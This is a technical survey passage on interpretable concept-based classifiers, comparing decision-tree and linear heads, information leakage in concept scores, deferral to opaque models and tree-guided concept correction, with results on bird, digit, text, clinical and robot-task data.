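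The main experiments use trees with exactly four nodes (five for ImageNet). UCF-101 contains stills from videos of human actions, and TinyImageNet contains low-resolution pictures from 200 classes. The linear head in the table is LaBo, an earlier model that uses the same candidate concepts. Accuracy is in percent, with the number of effective concepts in brackets.

| Data | Concepts in total | Linear head | Tree | Linear head, random phrases | Tree, random phrases |
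|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 90.9 (58) | 91.6 (7) | 89.2 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 71.0 (184) | 72.3 (55) | 68.5 | 62.0 |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 84.6 (191) | 84.6 (46) | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| CUB | 400 | 65.1 (358) | 65.7 (109) | 52.2 | 47.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 69.9 (369) | 70.8 (92) | 68.8 | 64.9 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.9 (868) | 72.9 (339) | 72.8 | 69.6 |

The tree matches the linear head with far fewer effective concepts, but on the bird data it is still hard to read. Its 400 concepts are split among four nodes, about 100 each. With 200 species, the tree has 203 branches, or about 51 per node. Each decision is therefore a linear head that weighs about 100 concepts to choose among about 51 branches. The tree uses 109 effective concepts per species, which is close to the 112 attributes that the standard linear head uses and far more than the five that Srivastava and colleagues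 recommend.

The linear head in this comparison also had no sparsity penalty. When Wang and Paschke limited both kinds of model to five effective concepts on CIFAR-10, the tree reached 90.7 percent and a linear head reached 85.9 percent. That linear head took its concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, so the choice of concepts may explain part of the gap.

Splitting the concepts among nodes keeps some irrelevant ones out of a prediction. For a picture of a cat, the linear head used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", which the tree uses only in its vehicle branch. Ignoring the calibration factors, the path probabilities of all classes add up to 1. If one class has more than half, no other class can have a higher probability, so concepts used only elsewhere in the tree can't change the answer. If the leading class has less than half, those concepts can change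 the answer, because it then depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

The columns for random phrases show the results of a test for leakage, in which each "concept" is a string of one to five random dictionary words and should be useless for classification. On CIFAR-10, the linear head reached 89.2 percent with these phrases, and the tree 76.5 percent. Wang and Paschke conclude that the tree resists leakage, but another of their tests suggests that the tree is less accurate on random phrases simply because each node gets only a share of them. With 16 random phrases for every node, the tree reached 76.0 percent, about the same as a linear head with 16 phrases in total, which reached 76.9 percent. On ImageNet, where each node has about 200 phrases, the tree still reached 69.6 percent with random words, only 3.3 points less than with real concepts.

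In a separate test, a tree that worked directly on CLIP's representations reached 72.1 percent accuracy on CUB, compared with 72.4 percent for a linear classifier on the same representations. Restricting the tree's nodes to named concepts lowered its accuracy to 65.8 percent, so most of the loss relative to the linear classifier comes from the concepts rather than the tree.

The concepts are often wrong, even when the prediction is right. A picture of a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk activated the concept "child-sized cleaning tool", probably because of the word "clean". For a belted kingfisher, "orange streaks" was active, though the picture doesn't show any. The path through the tree can still show where a prediction is doubtful. When the model confused a parking meter with a reel, the second step had a probability of only 69 percent, with the other 31 percent going to "Structures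 & Vehicles".

### A soft tree as the head

A tree with one leaf per class loses the main advantage of a decision tree over a linear head. If the only classes are "the species" and "everything else", the tree has a single decision node, which computes a weighted sum and so can express neither rule A nor rule B. A soft decision tree can express both because several of its leaves can predict the same class.

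Rodríguez, Cuéllar and Morales (2024), in *On the fusion of soft-decision-trees and concept-based models*, use a convolutional network to extract concepts from an image and a soft decision tree to classify the image from those concepts. Gradient descent can train the two together. The paper reports results competitive with the state of the art on two image data sets, so a tree over concepts can be a trainable head without an obvious loss of accuracy. However, competitive accuracy does not show whether the concepts kept their meaning under joint training, or how much the gradient through the tree contributed.

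With Frosst and Hinton's loss, the gradient that reaches concept k is

∂L/∂c_k = Σ_i P_i × β p_i(1 − p_i) × w_ik × D_i.

P_i is the probability that the bird reaches node i, and D_i is the expected loss to the right of the node minus the expected loss to the left. The middle factor, β p_i(1 − p_i), is close to zero when p_i is near 0 or 1, so training only weakly corrects a crest wrongly scored as 0, as with soft bins.

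Wang and Paschke object that in the tree of Rodríguez and colleagues, every node receives all the concepts and every leaf contributes to the predictions. Both features make the tree harder to read, but the formula shows that they also help train the encoder. A concept gets a training signal from every node that gives it weight and that the bird has some chance of reaching. If each node tested one concept and each bird followed a single path, a path of eight nodes would involve at most eight of the 112 concepts. The same signal can also encourage leakage, as in any joint training.

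### What hard routing costs

A single path is easier to read than a mixture, but there are different ways to choose it. Suppose the top node sends a bird right with probability 0.55, and the next node splits 60 to 40 between species A and B. The path probabilities are then 0.33 for A and 0.22 for B. On the left, species C gets 95 percent of the remaining 0.45, or 0.43. Taking the likelier branch at every node leads to A, but the most probable leaf is C, even though the first branch on its path had a probability of only 0.45.

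Wan and colleagues measured both methods. Their "soft" prediction already ends at a single leaf, because each class has only one, so the comparison shows the cost of committing to a branch at every node. Accuracy is in percent:

| Network | Data | Original classifier | Most probable leaf | Likelier branch at each node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.97 | 94.82 | 94.50 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 75.92 | 77.09 | 74.29 |
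| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 64.13 | 63.77 | 61.60 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 97.62 | 97.55 | 97.55 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 82.09 | 82.97 | 82.21 |
| WideResNet | TinyImageNet | 67.65 | 67.72 | 64.39 |

Hard routing reduces accuracy only slightly with ten classes, but by up to 3.3 points with 200. A tree with more classes has more decisions on the way to a leaf, and choosing the wrong branch near the top permanently rules out the right class. With ResNet-18, training each node separately to choose the right branch lowered the accuracy of hard routing from 74.29 to 73.23 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 61.60 to 58.89 percent on TinyImageNet.

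*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* describes a soft tree trained end to end with an image network, whose nodes compare the image with learned prototypes. The paper reports that the trained tree can switch to hard routing without losing accuracy, so the gap between soft and hard routing is not inevitable. But the tree learns from class labels alone, so its prototypes, like the nodes of a neural-backed tree, have no names until someone interprets them. Marton's GradTree avoids the gap in another way, by making hard decisions even during training, but it trains with the gradients of a different function from the one it computes.

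Wang and Paschke do not report the accuracy of Concept Flow Models with hard routing. In the three correct predictions they describe step by step, every chosen branch had a probability of at least 98.8 percent, so hard routing would have given the same answers. However, they selected those examples, and the 69 percent step in the parking-meter case shows that the probabilities are not always so high. Measuring the difference in accuracy between soft and hard routing would only require running the test pictures through the already trained model again, taking the more likely branch at each node.

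## Mixed concept bottleneck models: using a tree to find leakage

A tree that splits on soft crest scores can separate birds that all have crests. Suppose the encoder scores the tall crest of species A around 0.95 and the low crest of species B around 0.75, while species C has no crest and scores around 0.1. A tree on hard concepts can only separate C from the other two, but a tree on soft scores can also separate A from B by splitting at 0.83. An additive head can pick out species B with a curve that peaks at 0.75. But a score measures how confident the encoder is, so a reader can't tell from the plot whether species B has a low crest, as it does here, or whether leaves often hide the bird's head.

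In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) use this ability of trees to find leakage. In their mixed concept bottleneck model, they grow a tree on true yes-or-no concepts and then check which leaves can be split further using soft scores.

### Accurate concepts that still leak

Havasi and colleagues had already shown in their bird experiments that concept accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. The table gives their results in percent. A photograph counts in the last column only if the encoder got all 112 concepts right.

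| Concepts and training | Species right | All concepts right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8 | 48.1 |
| Soft, sequential | 73.9 | 46.1 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 75.4 | 47.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7 | 47.9 |
| Hard | 79.5 | 68.0 |

Lowering the weight of the concept loss from 1 to 0.1 raised species accuracy by 7.3 points and left concept accuracy unchanged. The extra information about species is probably in the exact concept scores, since the yes-or-no concept predictions were no better. Correcting concepts made both the sequential and joint models worse, even though the sequential model's encoder received no gradient from the species loss. All the soft models had linear heads, so leakage doesn't require a curved or tree-based head.

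Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the training objective allows leakage. The concept loss rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. A score could even encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly.

The test used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The task was to name the object's shape, and the concept list left out the colours of the floor and wall and the object's orientation. The remaining concepts were of little use, since a model that used hard concepts named only 29.7 percent of the shapes correctly. The standard concept bottleneck model named all of them. Its concept scores also removed 20.6 percent of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, beyond what the true concepts explained, although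 orientation was irrelevant to the task. An encoder can therefore pass on information that its training does not require.

### Extending a tree only where soft scores help

The obvious way to look for leakage is to grow one tree on hard concepts and another on soft scores, and compare them. Ragkousis and Parbhoo tried this on handwritten digits. The two trees can differ in their threshold at the very first question, so all the later questions apply to different groups of digits. Their method avoids this problem by keeping the hard tree and adding to it:

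1. Train the encoder on the concept labels and, separately, grow a "global tree" on the true concepts. Every leaf has to contain a minimum number of training cases.
2. Calibrate the encoder's probabilities, so that about 70 percent of the pictures with a crest score of 0.7 have a crest.
3. At each leaf, replace the true values of the concepts on its path with the calibrated scores. Leave all other concepts as 0 or 1, and try to grow a sub-tree with the same minimum leaf size.
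4. Where a sub-tree exists, attach it in place of the leaf.

For a new picture, the encoder's rounded predictions determine the path through the global tree, and its soft scores determine the path through any sub-tree.

All training cases at a leaf have the same true values for the concepts on its path. If "solid breast" is on the path, for example, either all the birds there have a solid breast or none do, so only the soft score can split them further on that concept. Keeping the same minimum leaf size matters because a lower minimum could allow more splits even without leakage.

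Calibration makes the new questions easier to read. For yes-or-no concepts, the method uses Platt scaling, which fits a smooth rising curve that maps old scores to new ones. Because the curve preserves the order of the scores, it changes only the threshold a person sees, not which birds a single cut can separate.

### Measuring the leak at a leaf

Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage as

I(y; c_soft | c_hard) = H(y | c_hard) − H(y | c_soft, c_hard).

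H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 1 for an even mix of two. The formula measures how much the soft scores reduce uncertainty about the answer y when the true concepts are already known.

The path to a leaf of the global tree has already used the true concepts, so the class entropy at the leaf estimates the first term, the uncertainty those concepts leave. After a soft split, the average entropy of the two new groups, weighted by their size, estimates the second term. The difference is the information gain, which many tree programs already compute to choose their splits.

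Suppose a leaf contains 100 photographs, 50 each of two species that both have a solid breast. The entropy is 1 bit. A cut at a breast score of 0.7 puts 40 birds of one species and 10 of the other below the threshold, and the reverse above it. Each new group has an entropy of

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits.

The information gain is therefore 0.28 bits, and the number of birds classified correctly rises from 50 to 80. With a minimum leaf size of 60, however, the tree could not make this split, so the method would find no leakage at this leaf even though the scores are the same.

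The estimate can also be too high, because a leaf conditions only on the concepts on its path, while the definition of leakage conditions on the whole list. If the minimum leaf size stops the tree before it has split on a helpful concept, a soft score can substitute for that concept and be mistaken for leakage.

Noise can inflate the estimate too, because a soft score offers many possible thresholds and the best one may look useful by chance. The minimum leaf size for the bird data was 1, so a sub-tree can keep splitting until every leaf contains a single species, even if the scores are random, as long as they differ between photographs. Ragkousis and Parbhoo report that the total gain on the birds fell as they added concepts, and take this as evidence that a fuller list of concepts reduces leakage. That may be true, but a fuller list also leaves less entropy at the leaves for noise to remove.

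In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues estimate the same quantity without using leaves. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the soft scores, then compare their average log loss. The comparison accounts for the whole concept list, but it doesn't show which cases the leakage affects. On artificial data with controlled leakage, XGBoost gave the most reliable estimates. Some of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

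*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much more information about the answer each concept's score carries than the concept's true value does. The two definitions can give different results. If the crest score also encodes whether the bird has an eye ring, Parisini and colleagues' measure counts that as leakage about the species, but the conditional measure doesn't if "eye ring" is in the concept list, because the true eye-ring value already provides the information.

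Across eight data sets, Parisini and colleagues' measure correlated with the accuracy that models lost when all their concepts were corrected, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. But a low value doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, an energy-based concept model scored 0.0017 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, while a standard concept model scored 0.0523.

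### What the leaking splits look like

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's smallest example uses the digits 6, 8 and 9 from Morpho-MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with measured shapes. The concepts describe the length, thickness and width of each digit. The global tree has 15 leaves, and soft scores from sequential training split three of them further. The largest information gain, 0.230 bits, came from a split on the score for "large length", which raised accuracy at that leaf from 44.9 to 57.7 percent. At the other two leaves, accuracy rose by about one and four percentage points.

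They also tested the method on all ten digits, on birds with only 45 of the 112 concepts, and on records of intensive-care patients. For the patients, the task was to predict survival from 18 concepts, which grade six organ systems as normal, moderate or severe. Accuracy is in percent:

| Model | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree on hard concepts | 47.20 | 46.51 | 81.65 |
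| Mixed tree, sequential | 49.62 | 47.39 | 82.05 |
| Tree on soft scores, sequential | 48.42 | 55.59 | 83.05 |
| Entropy-Net on soft scores, sequential | 52.26 | 65.23 | 83.34 |
| Network without concepts | 99.99 | 84.35 | 92.74 |

With sequential training, the mixed tree was only 0.4 to 2.4 points more accurate than the hard tree. On the bird data, keeping soft scores out of the global tree lowered accuracy by eight points compared with a tree that could use them from the start.

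Entropy-Net is a neural network that also produces a logical formula for each class. It was the most accurate concept model in the table, but its formulas matched its own predictions in only 78 percent of cases for the digits, 47 percent for the birds and 56 percent for the patients. A tree's rules always match its predictions because the tree uses those rules to make them. But a tree can still be hard to read. The mixed tree for the ten digits had 147 nodes with a minimum leaf size of 150, and 2,455 nodes with a minimum of 5.

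One leaking split separates two woodpecker species that the 45 concepts can't distinguish. If the encoder is less than 70 percent confident that the bird has a solid breast pattern, the tree predicts a red-bellied woodpecker; otherwise, it predicts a red-headed one. Ragkousis and Parbhoo looked at the photographs and suggest that this is because the red-headed woodpecker's breast is plain white, while the red-bellied woodpecker's often shows orange dots.

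If they are right, the score describes the breast better than the label does. The bird labels come from a majority vote within each species, so both species can have the label "solid" even if their breasts differ. The leakage measure counts any information in the score beyond the label as leakage, so it can't distinguish extra detail about the breast from information about the background.

Whether leakage appeared in the intensive-care trees depended on the minimum leaf size. With a minimum of 150 patients per leaf, the tree split patients with moderate kidney problems by the encoder's confidence in that grade, and those above 80 percent were more likely to survive. With a minimum of 70, the leak disappeared because the tree could split the same patients by the condition of their heart and circulation. This information was already in the concept list, but the larger minimum had kept it out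 of the tree.

With a minimum group size of 30, two new leaks appeared. Patients were more likely to survive if the encoder was more than 90 percent confident that their kidney problems were severe. Ragkousis and Parbhoo see this implausible rule as a sign of noisy concept labels. Small groups also make chance findings more likely, so a doctor would need to check such a rule on other patients before drawing conclusions from it.

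### How joint training bends the scores

In sequential training, the head can only use differences that the encoder already produces, while in joint training the gradient can create them. Suppose a bird of species B has a crest score of 0.86, on the wrong side of a soft cut at 0.83. The concept loss for a crested bird is −log(score), so lowering the score to 0.80 raises the concept loss from 0.15 to 0.22. With λ = 0.1, this adds only 0.007 to the total loss. If the lower score corrects the species prediction, the task loss may fall by much more. The encoder still predicts a crest, so its concept accuracy doesn't change.

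A differentiable head has this drawback because the gradient that can correct a wrong crest score can also shift a correct one if that improves the head's predictions. CART and boosted trees pass no gradient back to the encoder, so they can exploit leakage but can't train the encoder to produce it.

Parisini and colleagues show the effect in a simple task with two concepts, where the answer is yes if either is present. In a jointly trained model with λ = 0.01, the scores for one concept were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. On computer-generated pictures, two jointly trained models predicted every concept and every answer correctly. But when all concepts were set to their true values, the model with λ = 0.01 was 67 percentage points less accurate than a head trained on true concepts, while the model with λ = 0.1 was no less accurate.

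A larger λ reduced leakage but never removed it, and above about 10 the models either learned the task poorly or leaked more. Leakage was also higher in seven of nine comparisons when Parisini and colleagues gave a linear head a task that depended nonlinearly on the concepts. The encoder had apparently learned to supply what the head could not express. A head built from curves or a tree could remove that reason for leakage, but it also makes leaked information easier to use. Their comparison covered only linear heads, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

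Ragkousis and Parbhoo's joint version takes its scores from an encoder trained together with a linear layer. They then grow sub-trees on these scores, without calibration, so no gradient passes through the tree itself. On the three-digit example, sub-trees extended six leaves. Accuracy at each leaf is in percent, and a dash means that the method found no sub-tree:

| Leaf | Hard tree | Sequential | Joint | Information gain, joint (bits) |
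|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.82 | 45.76 | 60.45 | 0.191 and 0.191 |
| 9 | 52.57 | – | 90.72 | 0.795 |
| 10 | 58.29 | – | 91.49 | 0.715 |
| 13 | 39.18 | – | 81.98 | 0.931 |
| 14 | 44.91 | 57.70 | 80.65 | 0.968 |
| 15 | 55.14 | – | 84.19 | 0.911 |

A two-way split can gain at most 1 bit, so the split at leaf 14 is close to the maximum. In effect, the tree can identify the digit from a score that is supposed to describe its shape.

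On all ten digits, the joint version reached 83.16 percent task accuracy with λ = 0.1, compared with 49.62 percent for the sequential one, while average concept accuracy fell from 89.94 to 83.38 percent. With λ = 100, its task accuracy was only 50.72 percent. This fits the explanation that training on the task had distorted the concept scores. The bird results fit it less well, since accuracy was 56.55 percent with λ = 0.1 and still 56.29 percent with λ = 100, about nine points above the sequential version. The joint encoder also had 100 extra rounds of training, which may account for part of the difference.

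### What it costs to limit leakage

The simplest response is to stop the task gradient before it reaches the encoder. If the encoder then learns only from the concept loss, this amounts to sequential training. It prevents the head from distorting the scores but gives up the main advantage of a differentiable head. The scores can still leak, as they do in the sequential bird model.

Passing hard concepts to the head removes the fine detail in the scores. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage when the head was trained on true concepts. Makonnen and colleagues point to earlier evidence that hard concepts can still leak, though less. Both can be right, because the encoder's mistakes may carry information. If the encoder wrongly predicts a crest mainly for one species, the false prediction is a clue to that species. A head can learn this clue only if it is trained on predicted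 concepts.

Hard concepts also reduce accuracy. Havasi and colleagues attribute part of this loss to encoders that predict each concept separately and may therefore predict concepts that exclude each other. Their autoregressive encoder predicts each concept using its earlier predictions. It got all 112 concepts right in 81.4 percent of photographs and the species right in 81.7 percent, one point below the best soft model.

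This doesn't help when the list lacks a necessary concept, so they add a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no values that the model learns without labels. With 100 of these values, the bird model matched the accuracy of a leaky joint model, and corrections to the named concepts still worked. The extra values may have no recognisable meaning, but they are separate from the named concepts, and a user can choose to predict without them. Based on the reported times per round, training the bird model with both additions took about 4.9 hours, compared with 53 minutes for a standard soft model.

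Espinosa Zarlenga tested a larger side channel on the birds, with only 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled values. It reached 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained model without the channel. When training included a penalty for wrong predictions made from the true concepts, which keeps corrections working, on average 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those in the model without the channel. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as evidence that the two models use concepts in similar ways. But the channel added almost 26 points of accuracy, so the five largest weights leave out much of what determines the predictions.

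Almudévar and colleagues instead penalise scores for carrying information beyond their concepts. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty pulls each score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty is differentiable, so it works with joint training. On the birds, with 15 of 27 groups of attributes left out, the strongest penalty lowered species accuracy from 77.6 to 73.5 percent. Knowing the scores still reduced uncertainty about the missing attributes by 2.4 percent, compared with 3.8 percent without the penalty.

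If the penalty worked perfectly, each yes-or-no concept would have only two possible scores, apart from random noise, and an additive head would again be no more expressive than a linear one.

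## Small trees fitted to finished concepts: birds, text and robots

A decision tree keeps its advantage over a linear head even when every concept is either 0 or 1, because it can still combine concepts. Three recent systems fit ordinary trees after the concept encoder is trained. These trees don't provide the gradient that joint training needs, but standard programs can grow them, and each split tests a single named concept.

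### A tree that hands over difficult birds

A tree small enough to read is often too inaccurate to use. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) use a small tree for the easy cases and an opaque model for the difficult ones. Each leaf either predicts a class or defers every case that reaches it to the opaque model. The tree's coverage is the share of cases it classifies itself.

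Their simplest method grows a tree with CART in the usual way and then decides for each leaf separately. The user sets a price λ for deferring one case, and a leaf defers if

opaque model's errors + λ × number of cases < tree's errors,

counting the training cases in that leaf. At λ = 0.2, deferring five cases costs as much as one wrong answer. Suppose a tree has three leaves with 20 cases each:

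| Leaf | Tree's errors | Opaque model's errors | Defers if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | never defers |
| B | 8 | 4 | 0.2 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 0.5 |

With λ = 0.6, the tree answers all 60 cases and gets 60 percent of them right. With λ = 0.3, leaf C defers, so coverage falls to 67 percent and accuracy rises to 77 percent. With λ = 0, leaf B defers too, which lowers coverage to 33 percent and raises accuracy to 83 percent. This accuracy is higher than the opaque model's 80 percent because the tree makes fewer mistakes in leaf A.

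The user could instead set a limit on the share of deferred cases and search for the best combination of leaves within that limit. This search can find compromises that no value of λ produces, but on 13 tabular datasets with ordinary features it improved accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average.

For the birds, the opaque model is an image network with 22.2 million parameters that predicts the species directly from the photograph. Another network of the same type predicts the 112 concepts, and CART grows a tree of depth 8 on them. The tree can have up to 256 leaves, enough for each of the 200 species. Schwartz and colleagues compared the combination of opaque model and tree with a soft concept bottleneck model whose head is a two-layer network with about 60,000 parameters. With hard concepts, the combination matched the soft model's accuracy while the tree classified 57 percent of the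 photographs.

For those photographs, the path through the tree fully explains how the concepts led to the predicted species. It contains at most eight questions, and any other photograph with the same answers gets the same prediction. The tree uses the encoder's predicted concepts, which can be wrong, so a path can misdescribe a bird and still end at the right species.

For the other 43 percent, the path explains only why the tree deferred. In one example, the tree correctly identifies a green kingfisher but defers on a belted kingfisher. Both birds get the same answers to the first four questions, but the belted kingfisher's grey back then sends it down a different branch. After two more questions, about a grey forehead and a dagger-shaped bill, it reaches a leaf that defers to the image network. The network identifies the species correctly, but the path doesn't show how.

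Interventions are also limited for these photographs. The image network doesn't use the concepts, so correcting one can change the answer only if it sends the bird to a different leaf. In the soft concept model, every prediction depends on the concepts. The accuracy comparison is somewhat uneven because the tree is combined with a network that uses the whole photograph, while the 60,000-parameter head uses only concept scores. The overall accuracy also averages over both groups of photographs, so it doesn't show how often the tree is right on the 57 percent it answers, which someone relying on its explanations would need to know. Coverage may differ between species as well, and the tree may defer on every photograph of some species.

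### Whether the tree should know about the image network

CART doesn't take the image network into account while growing the tree, so it could choose the wrong splits. Suppose the network often fails on birds in flight. Whether a bird is flying reveals little about its species, so CART won't split on it, even though that split would identify the birds on which deferring to the network is a bad idea.

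Schwartz and colleagues developed two methods that take this into account. One modifies CART's measure of how mixed a group is, so that a group also counts as easy if the opaque model predicts it well. The other searches for the best possible tree instead of choosing one question at a time. Both were clearly better than plain CART on artificial data modeled on the birds-in-flight example, but on 15 real tables of ordinary features, all the methods were within 0.6 points of one another on average.

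A theorem for problems with two classes partly explains this. It assumes that the opaque model is equally accurate in every region of the data and that the leaves defer optimally. Compared with the best possible choice of tree and deferrals at the same coverage, plain CART then loses at most

R × (1 − 2R*).

R is the error of CART's tree when it never defers, and R* is the error of the best tree that never defers. If both are 10 percent, the loss is at most 8 points. If CART finds the best tree, the loss is at most 12.5 points, whatever that tree's error. The theorem doesn't cover classification into 200 species, and an image network is unlikely to be equally accurate on all of them, so the bird model might still gain from a tree that takes the network into account.

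Searching for the best tree helps with problems like rule B (a crest or an eye ring, but not both), which CART struggles to learn. On a test table whose label depends on how many features are present, the search averaged 72.5 percent accuracy across different levels of coverage, while plain CART averaged 51.6 or 54.3 percent, depending on its splitting measure. That test had only about 50 cases, and the search does not scale well. It ran out of memory on a table of 8,124 mushrooms with 112 yes-or-no features, the same number as the bird concepts.

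### A sum of small trees

A single tree is inefficient when many concepts have small, separate effects. To add the effect of a wing bar to every prediction, it has to repeat the wing bar split in every branch. A sum of trees can give the wing bar its own tree and use another tree for a combination such as rule B. FIGS (Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums) builds models of this kind.

Such sums suit hard concepts because any function of yes-or-no concepts is a weighted sum of their products when 1 stands for "present" and −1 for "absent". Rule B, for example, is −(crest × eye ring), which is 1 when exactly one feature is present and −1 otherwise. With 112 concepts there are 2¹¹² products, so no method could learn all their weights. FIGS searches for a good approximation made of shallow trees. Trees with three questions on a path can express combinations of three concepts, including the rule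 about an odd number of three features, which pairwise terms cannot express. But FIGS is greedy, so it may not find such a rule.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use FIGS to replace a trained head. They round the predicted concepts to 0 or 1, then fit the trees to reproduce the original head's output from the rounded values (distillation). On the bird data, this gave 30 trees with 200 questions in total and at most three questions on any path.

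They tested the method on two bird data sets and two text data sets. TravelingBirds uses the CUB photographs but changes the background that goes with each species between training and testing. AGNews contains news articles on four topics, and CEBaB contains restaurant reviews with ratings from 1 to 5. For the texts, the language model GPT-4 proposed and scored the concepts. The table compares the most accurate original head with the trees distilled from it. The figures are accuracy in percent, except for CEBaB, where they are the share of the variance in ratings that the model explains.

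| Data | Original head | Original accuracy | FIGS | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | linear | 79.8 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| TravelingBirds | linear | 51.8 | 47.9 | 47.7 |
| AGNews | transformer | 89.6 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| CEBaB | transformer | 0.868 | 0.871 | 0.877 |

On the birds, the linear head was the most accurate original head, and replacing it with trees lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on both data sets. The rounding may have caused much of this loss, since XGBoost lost about as much with 6,000 trees as FIGS did with 30. The encoder was trained jointly with λ = 0.01, so its raw scores probably leaked a lot of information about the species, and rounding removes the fine differences that carry some of it.

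On the text datasets, a linear head reached 84.8 percent on AGNews and 0.761 on CEBaB. A transformer did better on both, and the small trees kept most or all of that advantage. These results are evidence that combinations of concepts matter more for these texts than for the birds. The evidence from AGNews is weak, because the trees classified ten more of the 250 test articles correctly than the linear head did, and a network with two hidden layers did worse than the linear head.

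A sum of trees was also much more accurate than a single tree on TravelingBirds. FIGS reached 47.1 percent, while the single tree of depth 8 that Shen and colleagues distilled from a transformer head reached 32.2 percent. This gap may help explain why Schwartz and colleagues' single tree, also of depth 8, had to defer on so many birds. But the sum takes longer to read, because following one prediction completely requires reading 30 short paths and adding up 30 contributions to each species' score.

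### Choosing which concepts to check

A person in a hurry can't check all 112 concepts. Shen and colleagues use the trees to choose which ones to check for each case:

1. Run the rounded concepts through every tree and record what each tree adds to the score of each class.
2. For each tree, take the absolute values of these contributions and compute their variance across the classes. For a single numerical answer, use the absolute value of the contribution itself.
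3. Sort the trees from the highest value to the lowest.
4. Ask the person to check the concepts on the path through the top tree, then those on the path through the next tree, and so on.

Suppose one tree adds 3, 0 and 0 to the scores of three species, and another adds 1 to all three. The variances are 2 and 0, so the person checks the first tree's concepts. This makes sense because adding 1 to every score doesn't change which species scores highest. But with two classes, a tree that adds 2 to one score and subtracts 2 from the other also gets a variance of 0, although it may decide the answer. The problem should be smaller with 200 species, where a tree is unlikely to change every score by the same amount.

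In the bird experiments, the corrections came from the data set's labels. To test the ranking separately from the head, Shen and colleagues kept the original linear head and corrected concepts in the order given by FIGS, in an order based on the linear head's contributions, or at random. The FIGS order improved accuracy much more than the linear one. The linear method ranks concepts one at a time, while FIGS selects up to three concepts that matter in combination. The FIGS order did better even though its later selections often included concepts already checked, since FIGS tends to repeat concepts that appear in several trees.

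They also replaced the linear head with the FIGS trees. The trees started out less accurate but overtook the linear head after three rounds of corrections on CUB and one on TravelingBirds. Each round corrected up to three concepts. On TravelingBirds, the trees needed seven rounds to match the linear head's accuracy after 30. Part of this advantage comes from how concepts are corrected. The trees receive a corrected concept as 0 or 1, while the linear head receives a percentile of the concept's training scores, as in the experiments of Koh and colleagues. Using a percentile can change a score, and sometimes the answer, even when the encoder was right about the concept.

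The text data sets have no human concept labels, so three doctoral students labelled a small number of texts that the model had misclassified. The linear head still made the predictions. The FIGS order needed fewer rounds to correct a mistake than the other two orders, and it corrected all the texts they did plus some others. The linear order did worse than random choice. These tests used only misclassified texts, so they don't measure how often a correction would make a right answer wrong.

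In one review, a customer praised the food and service, wished the music had been quieter, and gave a rating of 4. The linear head predicted 5, partly because it relied on the concept "Customer Expectations", which the review doesn't mention. FIGS put that concept in its first group, together with "Overall Satisfaction" and "Service Quality", and one round of corrections fixed the prediction.

When the linear head makes the predictions, the FIGS trees only approximate it, much as the Hoeffding model approximated an object detector. The trees' ranking can still be useful, but their paths explain a prediction exactly only when the trees replace the linear head.

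### A tree that chooses a robot's next action

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree to decide what a robot arm should do next. After each step, the tree chooses from the robot's existing skills, such as opening a microwave or moving an object. It bases the choice on concepts like "bread inside microwave", which the encoder scores from a camera image.

A language model proposed candidate concepts for each of four tasks. The researchers reviewed these by hand and removed unsuitable ones, leaving 11 to 21 per task. Another model, GPT-5.1, labelled each concept as true or false in training images. A small layer on top of a fixed image network then learned to predict these labels, so the robot doesn't need GPT-5.1 while working. A standard program fitted a decision tree of depth 7 or less to the layer's soft concept scores. In the version with history, the tree also gets the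 scores from the previous step.

Wen and colleagues compared the tree with a sparse linear head on the same concept scores. They measured the completion rate, the share of a task's steps that the system chooses correctly before its first mistake. If the fourth choice in a ten-step task is wrong, the completion rate is 30 percent, even if the later choices would have been right. The table gives averages over five training runs for the version with history. The last two columns show the number of concepts each head used.

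| Task | Completion, tree | Completion, linear | Questions per decision, tree | Concepts, tree | Concepts, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits-Snacks | 94.9% | 100.0% | 3.2 | 5.4 | 16.0 |
| Heat-Bread | 84.6% | 79.7% | 3.8 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Cola | 95.1% | 87.3% | 4.1 | 8.4 | 14.0 |
| Coffee | 37.1% | 18.2% | 5.8 | 14.0 | 13.4 |

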